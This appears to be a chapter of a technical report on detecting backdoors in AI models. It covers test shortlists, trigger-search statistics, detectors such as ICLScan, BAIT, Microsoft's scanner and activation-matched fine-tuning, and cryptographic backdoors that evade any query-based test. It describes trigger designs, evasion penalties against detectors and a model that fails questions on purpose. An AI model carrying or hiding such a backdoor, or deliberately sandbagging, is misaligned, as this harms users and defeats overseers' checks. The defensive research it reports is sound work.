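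### A shortlist for a coding agent

The company that downloaded a coding model in the earlier example can now rank the possible backdoors by how much harm each would do and how easily its trigger could reach the agent.

| Suspected trigger | Suspected behaviour | What to supply | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a package, web page or repository | Runs a command or sends out credentials | Realistic tasks with tools, varied files and fake credentials | Every command and outside request |
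| The company's own code, or a major project it works on | Adds a security flaw | The same bug in that code and in unrelated code | Added lines and flaws, even if the fix works |
| A date | Either of the above | The same tasks with past, present and future dates | The same evidence on each date |
| A company, country or political group | Writes less secure code or refuses | The same tasks with only the name changed, many times each | Flaws and refusals for each name |
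| A secret instruction from an outsider | Repeats private fine-tuning queries | Requests for training queries, after fine-tuning | Exact matches with the company's data |

The last row applies only if the company fine-tunes on private data and lets outsiders use the fine-tuned model. Disabled refusals are a low priority because only employees will send the agent requests. In every test, the company should also record the number of tokens and tool calls, since this takes little effort and may reveal wasted computation.

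Fine-tuning and compression don't need their own rows, because the company can cover both by running these tests on the exact model it will deploy and repeating them whenever it fine-tunes the model further or changes the compression format.

### A shortlist for an image classifier

A traffic-sign classifier in a vehicle has fewer triggers and harmful behaviours to look for. The model has a fixed set of labels, so the tester can start with the most dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker can change the sign but normally not the camera's image file, which limits the possible triggers.

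1. **A sticker or small object on the sign.** The tester supplies photographs of real signs with objects of different shapes, colours and positions, and records the errors for each pair of labels.
2. **An ordinary feature of the scene, such as a background or type of weather.** The tester varies one feature at a time. An error here may be a shortcut that the model learned by accident, but it is still dangerous.
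3. **Compression for the vehicle's computer.** The tester repeats the first two tests on the compressed model and compares the labels with those from the full-precision model.
4. **A scene that slows the system down.** This matters mainly if a detector first has to find the signs. One common step compares overlapping candidate boxes, and its cost can grow with the square of their number, so ten times as many boxes may need a hundred times as many comparisons.

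A faint pattern across the whole image is a low-priority trigger for the vehicle, because it would have to survive printing, distance and changing light. It would be a top priority for a service that moderates uploaded pictures, because the attacker can send the exact file.

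## Testing a model through its inputs and outputs

A tester with one of these shortlists knows which inputs to try and what to look for in the model's replies. The tests require only query access, so both customers who rent a model and companies that have downloaded one can run them. The value of a clean result depends mainly on whether any test input contained the trigger.

### The chance of meeting the trigger

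Suppose a share p of the available test inputs contains the trigger, and the tester draws N of them at random. One input misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and all N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one test contains the trigger is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Inputs that contain the trigger | Chance of meeting it in 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
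|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000,000 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

The tester also has to see the backdoor work. If it fires on a share s of triggered inputs, and the tester recognises a share r of the resulting outputs, p in the formula becomes p × s × r. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor fired on roughly 8% of attempts, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, even a tester who had the right trigger and recognised every malicious command would need about 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

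A shortlist of suspected triggers helps by raising p. The same 3,000 tests could try each of 30 triggers 100 times. If one of the 30 is real and works on 8% of attempts, the tester has a better than 99.9% chance of seeing the target behaviour at least once.

This calculation assumes that a single bad output reveals the backdoor. That holds for a command that uploads credentials, which a clean agent should never issue. But clean models also write insecure code, so to detect a backdoor that inserts it, the tester has to compare how often it appears with and without the suspected trigger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,100 answers in each condition.

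### What 3,000 clean results establish

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every test result is clean. If a model failed on 0.1% of inputs, a tester would see 3,000 clean results in a row only about 5% of the time. So after 3,000 clean results, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after N clean results is about 3/N.

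The bound covers only inputs like those tested. Suppose the company with the coding agent draws 3,000 tasks at random from its own issue tracker and sees nothing wrong. It still knows nothing about how the agent will behave when it reads a package that an attacker edited last week. The attacker chooses when the trigger appears, so its frequency in past inputs doesn't predict its frequency in future ones. If the trigger is a date, the agent could pass every test until that day and fail every task afterwards.

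The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 30 tasks, the evidence may be closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the bound for 30 tests is about 10%. Even with a bound of 0.1%, an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day could fail ten times a day.

### Searching for an unknown string

Finding an unknown trigger by trying every possible string can take thousands of years. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ candidates. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. On average, the tester would find the trigger after about 16,000 years.

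Each additional token multiplies the search time by 100,000. Finding a one-token trigger would take less than two minutes, and finding a two-token trigger would take up to 116 days. Putting many candidates into one long prompt would reduce the number of queries, but the model would still have to read about 10¹⁵ tokens in total. A backdoor that the attacker trained on normal requests might also fail to activate when its trigger appears in the middle of random text.

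### Triggers that also work in part

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models often respond to part of the trigger alone, which makes the search easier. They tested this on models that repeated a hostile sentence when given a five-token trigger. They drew 100 random samples of the trigger's tokens at each size from zero to five, and added each sample to prompts the models had not seen in training.

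The results varied a good deal between models. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and one punctuation mark could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had high activation rates, especially with three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4-mini-instruct was less susceptible. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. Susceptibility had no clear connection with model size or fine-tuning method.

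If a single token can activate a backdoor, as with the one in Gemma, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary in a few minutes, even with several prompts for each. Partial triggers help much less if activation takes three tokens. If any three of the trigger's five tokens work, in any order, then 60 of the 10¹⁵ three-token strings activate the backdoor, and a random search at 1,000 queries a second would still take more than 500 years on average. The tester would then need some other clue.

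An attacker can also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could suppress the response to inputs that nearly match it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, did something similar by training four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply only if the prompt contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The clean training examples included prompts that lacked one or more of the strings. The number of examples needed grew with the number of strings.

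A backdoor trigger that requires an exact match could stop working if the attacker places it on a web page and another program shortens or reformats the text before it reaches the model. An attacker who can type the trigger directly into a chat window doesn't have this problem. A tester should therefore expect exact triggers in chat, and triggers that still work after small changes where other programs process the text first.

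### Feeding the replies back

Hasan and Hossain tested models in loops, feeding each reply back to the model as the next prompt. The tester doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the model may produce it. Each loop ran for up to ten steps, and every step was a new conversation containing only the previous reply.

For comparison, Hasan and Hossain sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding anything back. This exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 pairings of model and prompt, compared with 23 for the loops. The one success came from a prompt about lost credentials, which was close to the planted triggers because most of them concerned credentials.

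The conditions favoured the loops, because 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples contained a backdoor and the triggers were everyday phrases, such as a request to see one's login details. A model trained mostly on such examples may well drift towards them in conversation. It would have much less to drift towards if a provider hid one rare string among mostly clean examples. Hasan and Hossain's figures are therefore weak evidence about a carefully planted backdoor.

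| Model | Starting prompts that exposed the backdoor, of 20 | False alarms on the clean version, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0 |

The detector raised the false alarms because it recognised malicious output by looking for certain words. The clean Llama model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of AI, and in another conversation it wrote a science-fiction story about surveillance. The single detection on the backdoored Llama model was also in the surveillance category and followed the prompt "What is AI?", so it may have been another false alarm.

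If a tester flags a model after any alarm, the method flags five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones, which gives an advantage of 0.67 in the guessing game described earlier. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms. But Hasan and Hossain found that cut-off using the same results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

The loops take little enough compute to be worth running on any downloaded model. They depend on drift, a trigger that the model might write by itself, and malicious output that is recognisable. If an agent's target behaviour requires tools, a plain-text loop will not show it.

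### Teaching the model a second trigger

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *ICLScan* (2025) describes a detector based on this ability. The tester invents a new trigger and writes a prompt of mostly ordinary examples. A small share of the examples contain the invented trigger, followed by the suspected target behaviour. The tester then asks a question that contains the trigger.

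A clean model tends to follow most of the examples and answer normally. A backdoored model has already learned to switch to the target behaviour at a signal, and the detector's designers found that such a model adopts a second signal much more readily. The tester repeats the question and flags the model if it shows the target behaviour more often than a set threshold. According to Hasan and Hossain, 10 to 20 queries are enough.

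In the original experiments, ICLScan's precision (the share of flagged models that have a backdoor) and recall (the share of backdoored models that it flags) both approached 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues got much lower detection rates with ICLScan on their own backdoored models, even though they put the exact target sentence into the examples. Without full knowledge of the target, ICLScan detected none of those models.

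They also tried BAIT, a detector that searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that text, then adds tokens to which the model assigns a high probability across a range of ordinary prompts. This requires access to token probabilities as well as output text, and it assumes that the backdoor always produces the same output. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected in the replication.

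| Backdoored models | ICLScan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 33.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 76.9% |

BAIT's search often selected strings that scored higher than the true target, so a second language model had to pick out the suspicious ones. A harmless phrase that the tested model repeats often can be hard to distinguish from a planted one in such a search.

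Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the comparison to evaluate their own scanner, which also examines the model's internal activity. They may not have tuned the rival methods as carefully as those methods' designers would have, but the difference between near-perfect results and 0% is still too large to ignore. Before running ICLScan on an unfamiliar model, a company should plant a backdoor in a similar model and check that ICLScan finds it.

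Both methods also depend on the model having learned the link between trigger and response. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), neither flagged a backdoor whose link is not stored in the model. ICLScan also requires the tester to demonstrate the target behaviour, so it can test for a backdoor that causes a specific behaviour, such as refusal, but not for backdoors in general.

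### Checking that the test text arrives

A tester learns nothing about a suspected trigger if it never reaches the model. Software usually changes the input before the model receives it. The chat template adds markers and sometimes extra instructions. If the conversation is too long, the software may cut the beginning, middle or end, or replace old messages with a summary. Software that runs an agent may also shorten web pages and tool results.

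Each of these steps can remove or alter a trigger. A program that drops the oldest text will delete a trigger at the start of a long conversation but keep one at the end. A summary may keep a message's topic but lose its exact wording, which would disable a trigger that is a fixed string but perhaps not one based on topic. Some templates insert today's date, so a tester who writes a future date into the prompt may give the model two dates.

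If only a fifth of 3,000 tests deliver the suspected trigger intact, the tester has run 600 useful tests, and a clean result puts the upper bound on the failure rate for that trigger at 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If none of the tests deliver the trigger, they set no bound on that rate.

A company that runs the model itself can check this directly:

1. Put a harmless marker of the same length and type in the place where the suspected trigger would go, such as a tool result or an early message.
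2. Record the final list of tokens that the program passes to the model, after the template and any shortening.
3. Confirm that the marker is there, complete and in the expected position.
4. Swap the marker for the suspected trigger, run the test and keep the token list with the result.

Checking the list of tokens the model receives matters because two strings that look alike can split into different tokens, and some programs replace unusual characters. A customer of an online service cannot see this list, but can ask the model to repeat a marker from the start of a long conversation, or compare the billed number of input tokens with the expected number. Both checks can reveal missing text, but neither proves that the text arrived unchanged.

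The company should run each test twice, once sending the prompt straight to the model and once sending it through the complete agent program. If a backdoor fires only in the direct test, the agent program is blocking it by accident, and a later update could let the trigger through.

### A trigger that requires a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors will stay hidden from any tester who only sends inputs and reads outputs, although better search methods and larger budgets will expose more of the others. Their proof concerns a classifier with two possible answers, such as a bank's model that approves or refuses loans.

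In a first, simple version of the backdoor, the attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret list of n bits, one for each group. Each bit sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in its group must be odd or even. An added piece of the network checks these counts. If all n groups match, this piece gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise the original network answers.

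A given input passes this check by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 128 is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An attacker who knows the secret list can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. Near misses don't help a tester, because an input that matches the list in 127 groups gets the same ordinary answer as one that matches it in 60. But anyone who reads the network can find the list, and anyone who sees enough triggered inputs can work it out.

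The full construction replaces the list with a digital signature, which phones use to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. The signer can use a private key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether a signature fits a message, but not to produce a valid signature for a new message.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker generates a private key sk and a public key vk.
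2. The attacker treats every input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a block of bits σ where a signature could go.
3. The attacker adds a routine to the model that uses vk to check whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker takes an input, sets y, computes the signature with sk and writes it into σ.

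If h is the original model, the backdoored model h̃ gives

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The attacker changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is now the length of the signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the attacker could hide such a signature by changing the last bit of 513 of them, which nobody would see. In the bank example, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a dishonest provider who sells applicants small changes to their profiles that guarantee a loan.

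### Why queries cannot find it

The models h̃ and h give different answers only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which they differ would therefore have forged a signature without the private key. No tester can do this efficiently if signatures can't be forged efficiently.

A tester who sends any feasible number of queries will therefore almost certainly get the same answers from the backdoored model as from the clean one. This makes the tester's advantage in the guessing game practically zero, even with methods that nobody has invented yet. The two models are also equally accurate on clean inputs, so users see no drop in performance.

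The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers can build secure signatures from them. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. A flaw in one signature scheme would not undo the result, because the construction works with essentially any secure scheme. The proof also assumes that the tester can do only a feasible amount of computation, since someone with unlimited time could try every signature.

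Captured triggers are of limited use against this backdoor. A bank that found a triggered application in its records could resubmit it, and the model's approval would be good evidence of a backdoor. But the signature is valid only for that application. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, so blocking the known ones would not stop the attacker from making more.

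Adding random noise to every input can disable this backdoor too, because in the basic construction one changed bit in the signed content or the signature makes the check fail. The attacker can counter this with an error-correcting code, which stores the signature with enough redundancy to survive small changes.

### What someone with the weights can see

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide their construction's checking routine from someone who holds the model's weights, and a separate signature checker running beside the main network could look very strange. They sketch versions in which the check takes only four layers and might blend in better, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss it.

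An inspector who finds the signature-checking routine still can't trigger the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key, which can be used to verify signatures but not to create them. But finding the routine would usually be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model. A loan classifier has no legitimate use for such a routine, so the inspector could reject the model or remove the routine without triggering the backdoor.

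Their other construction tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights. But as *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains, this method works only for very specific training algorithms, whereas an attacker can add a signature check to any deep learning model.

### From classifiers to language models

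Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. According to Kaneko, they compiled cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They call the resulting backdoor unelicitable because a defender cannot make the model show the target behaviour, even with full access to the weights. The defender may have no efficient way to work out which inputs the hidden check accepts.

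To plant a trigger condition that nobody can learn from examples, an attacker has to write to the weights. Kaneko argues that poisoned training data alone cannot plant one. If a model trained on examples labelled "trigger" or "no trigger" can tell new examples apart, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So if a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's own model will fail to learn it.

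Kaneko tested this on the four language models, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. A list triggered the backdoor if a weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Only the attacker knew the weights. In the easy version, only one of the 16 positions counted toward the sum. In the hard version, all 16 had random weights. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 triggered examples.

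| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model's accuracy on its training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Backdoored model's accuracy on new lists | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's accuracy on new lists | 85–93% | 48–51% |

In the hard version, the models memorised much of their training data but did no better than chance on new lists, so the attacker had no working backdoor. In the easy version, the defender recovered the rule almost as well as the attacker had planted it, even though the attacker kept the position secret. The experiment tested only one kind of hard rule and only ordinary fine-tuning, but the argument behind it applies to any rule that an attacker tries to teach a model only through the labels of its training examples.

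The result doesn't help a tester who has never seen the backdoor fire. Kaneko's defender starts with thousands of examples already labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, but the difficulty in query-only testing is finding the first example that does. An attacker can defeat such a tester without cryptography by using a random ten-token trigger that works only when entered in full, which would take far longer to guess than the three-token trigger above. The signature matters against a defender who also has the weights, because it prevents that defender from using them to reconstruct a working trigger.

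## Inspecting a model's weights and internal activity

A tester who can only send queries learns very little from each failed guess at a trigger. A defender who has the weights can use gradients to improve the next guess and record the network's activity as it processes each input. They can also search the weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model.

### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

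Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes a suspect model behave as if triggered. Wang, Yao and colleagues published the best-known early method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on how much a picture must change before an image classifier mislabels it. Making a clean classifier label every picture as a speed-limit sign usually takes a large change to each picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to give that label whenever a small sticker is present, a change the size of the sticker is enough.

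For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ to put there. The search minimises

Σₓ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The first part is small when the network F assigns the altered images to class t. The second part, the sum of the mask's values, keeps the change small. The defender gets one mask size per class and looks for a class whose mask is unusually small.

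Suppose a classifier has ten classes, with mask sizes of 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66 and 70 pixels. The median size is 60.5, and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from 60.5) is 4.5. The method divides each class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, and flags a small mask if the result is above 2. The class with the 9-pixel mask scores 7.7, so the method flags it.

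Choudhary and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse works against small patches but can miss a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp. A small mask may also come from a shortcut that a model without a backdoor learned by accident.

The method does not carry over to language models, mainly because it needs a separate search for every class. A traffic-sign classifier might have 43 classes, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. At one minute per search, 43 classes would take 43 minutes, while 100,000 tokens would take 69 days, and that covers only the first token of the attacker's text. Gradients are also less useful because they describe the effect of a small change, and a tester can only replace a token with a different one, not change it slightly.

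Even a perfect search for triggers would produce many false positives, because a clean language model will write almost any sentence when prompted to. Finding a short input that produces a given output therefore doesn't by itself suggest a backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal candidate triggers. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

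1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat template, and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes one, and a backdoored model often writes a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins strings that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the raw material for the search.
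3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes what the model writes.

The first step worked well on the researchers' own models. When they had trained a model to give a fixed reply to a trigger, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

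The score in the third step has three parts. The attention score measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate trigger. In each layer, a language model assigns attention weights, which set how much each token uses information from each earlier one. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over several layers. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the score is

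L_attn = 1/((N − X)·X) · Σ_{i>X} Σ_{j≤X} Aᵢⱼ

or in words, the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this weight was low for real triggers, whose tokens gave most of their attention to each other. When a trigger produces a fixed reply, the model has little need to combine it with the question.

The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

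H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero. Candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token also bring it close to zero, so the scanner adds penalties to rule them out.

For the divergence score, the scanner first records the model's normal reply to a prompt, b₁ to b_S. It then adds the candidate and measures how likely that same reply still is:

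L_div = 1/(S · log|V|) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The score falls as the normal reply becomes less likely.

The scanner combines the three scores in a weighted sum. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when they looked for fixed replies and attention the most when they looked for insecure code. For fixed replies, the last step measured whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions became nearly identical, and for code it counted security flaws. A defender doesn't need to know the exact target behaviour to use the scanner, but one who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to run both versions.

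### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. These rates would give it an advantage of 0.88 in the guessing game described earlier. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

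The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers used several fine-tuning methods. But all the models had the same trigger and target sentence, and half of the training examples were poisoned. The result shows that the scanner works across many models, but gives little evidence of how it would do against other backdoors.

In three of the five missed models, the search settled on a fragment of the target sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. The scanner didn't always need the exact trigger. For one Llama model, the winning candidate shared little more than a punctuation mark with the real trigger, yet it activated the backdoor every time.

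Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that led to insecure answers on 80% of the test prompts.

The insecure-code test flags a model if any of the ten candidates more than doubles its rate of vulnerable answers on only 20 prompts. If a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, a harmless candidate would have about a 4% chance of producing five or more vulnerable answers in 20, which is enough to flag the model. If the ten candidates behaved independently, the test would falsely flag roughly a third of such models. The fixed-reply test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result does not rule out a high false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

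The researchers compared their scanner with BAIT, the method mentioned earlier that searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

| Backdoored models | Number | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 83.3% |

BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 rather than whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so each BAIT group may have included one extra model. If the extra models were clean and BAIT correctly passed them, the two methods found the same number of backdoors in the Phi and Llama families. The scanner has other advantages, though. It recovers a working trigger, and it can look for insecure code, which BAIT cannot. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size.

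The scanner's main weakness is that it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. A provider who edits a few neurons directly, as in Lazarus, may leave no such examples for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed-string triggers and acknowledge that their study does not cover context-dependent ones.

### A backdoor that barely leaks

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounds obsessed with the series. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

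About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, which probably explains part of the difference. The texts were also only 30 tokens long, and Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the scanner's remaining steps. But if only one text in 512 contains anything close to the trigger, a method that looks for frequently repeated strings will not find it.

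### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, does not need the model to leak anything. The defender takes a public model that they believe is clean and trains it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If Θₛ are the suspect's weights and Θᵣ those of the copy, called the reference, training minimises

Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; Θᵣ) − hₗ(x; Θₛ)‖²

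where hₗ is the activity in layer l at the end of the prompt. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x; Θᵣ), hₗ(x; Θₛ)))

The cosine is 1 if the two models' activity points in the same direction, so a high score means that they process the prompt differently. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme.

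This helps because prompts near the trigger also score highly, even if they do not activate the backdoor. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on many different subjects. For each group, they calculated a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations the group's score lay above the average.

| What the suspect model does | Related group of prompts | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter in general | 6.1 |
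| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution if the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Answers harmful requests that end with a secret string | Methods for cyberattacks | 5.8 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Ordinary Qwen2.5 model, tested for political censorship | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 3.6 |

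If the scores of 518 groups were normally distributed, the highest would be about 3 by chance, so the education-policy group would not stand out by itself, although groups about official roles and political views also scored close to 3. For the model with the secret string, the ranking is evidence that someone changed how the model treats harmful requests, but it doesn't reveal the string. This evidence is imperfect because two honestly trained models can also differ in what they refuse.

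The method produces a ranking, which doesn't by itself show whether a model has a backdoor. A clean model would also have a top ten, so the defender has to know what the list looks like for clean models. The test also somewhat favoured the method because the researchers themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers, although a language model wrote most of the groups without being told about any backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

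The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. For two backdoored Qwen models, the researchers repeated the test with a Llama model as the reference. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.28, the score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. For one of the two models, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant.

### An attacker who knows the method

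Haselhorst and colleagues used the Harry Potter backdoor to test the penalty described earlier, which keeps the model's activity close to a clean model's. The table gives the results when the attacker applied the penalty to ordinary prompts and near misses of the trigger. The last column gives the Harry Potter group's place in the defender's ranking.

| Strength of the penalty | Fires when it should | Fires when it shouldn't | Rank of 518 |
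|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide from the method without breaking the backdoor. At a strength of 10, the backdoor still worked almost half the time, and a defender who read only the top ten or twenty groups would have missed it. However, users might soon notice a backdoor that fires on 8% of the inputs it should ignore.

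When the attacker applied the penalty only to near misses, the group stayed between ranks 9 and 16, and the backdoor fired on 35% to 44% of triggered inputs. The experiment covered only one backdoor and one kind of penalty.

A defender can also combine the method with free generation. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, between two texts of numerical nonsense. A defender could therefore generate many more texts and read only the highest-scoring ones, though generating text takes far more compute than scoring existing prompts.

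### Recognising a trigger without controlling it

A defender who has found internal activity connected with a trigger might try to disable the backdoor by suppressing that activity. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

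Some features responded almost only to triggered prompts, but many of them turned out not to cause the switch to French. Removing features from the attention and feed-forward parts of the network rarely stopped the switch. But removing selected features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, reduced the rate of French replies by up to 79 percentage points.

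This experiment started from a known trigger, which made detection easier. When triggered examples made up about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders, the median detection score for the French trigger in the best-studied layer was 1.0, the maximum. When they made up 0.02%, as in the model's ordinary training mixture, the median was 0.32. A defender who didn't know the trigger could not raise the share of triggered examples in this way.

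*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, examines backdoors from a user's perspective. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Such changes could easily conceal a backdoor. The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect backdoored behaviour, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not have the trigger.

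### Scanning adapters

Because adapters are small, a repository can scan them in large numbers. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes the company's two-stage method for catching backdoored adapters before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own method, so a customer should ask how often it flags clean adapters and test it on their own adapters.

Academic researchers have built a similar scan that reads only the weights. *Weight space Detection* computes statistics of an adapter's changes to a model's attention layers, such as how strongly those changes concentrate in a few directions.

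*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that a scan of adapter weights cleanly separated poisoned adapters from benign ones in tests on three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The scan needs neither the trigger nor the training data, but the researchers first calibrated it on 400 benign adapters for each base model.

A weight-based detector calibrated on one base model may not work on another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found this limitation in its own weight-based detector, while a detector based on the model's behaviour worked on other models without adjustment. The study also traced the backdoor mainly to the feed-forward layers. A scan of only the attention layers would have nothing to examine if an attacker put the whole adapter in other layers.

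### Hiding a direction in random numbers

All these methods look for traces left by known kinds of attack. Some backdoors may leave no trace that any practical method can find, even with full access to the weights. The argument for this is based on a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA.

Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. Imagine a table in which each row is a list of d random numbers. In an untouched table, the rows vary equally in every direction. In an altered table, they vary slightly more along one secret direction v, which involves only k of the d columns. The problem is to decide which kind of table one has:

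untouched: each row drawn from N(0, I)
altered: each row drawn from N(0, I + θ·vvᵀ)

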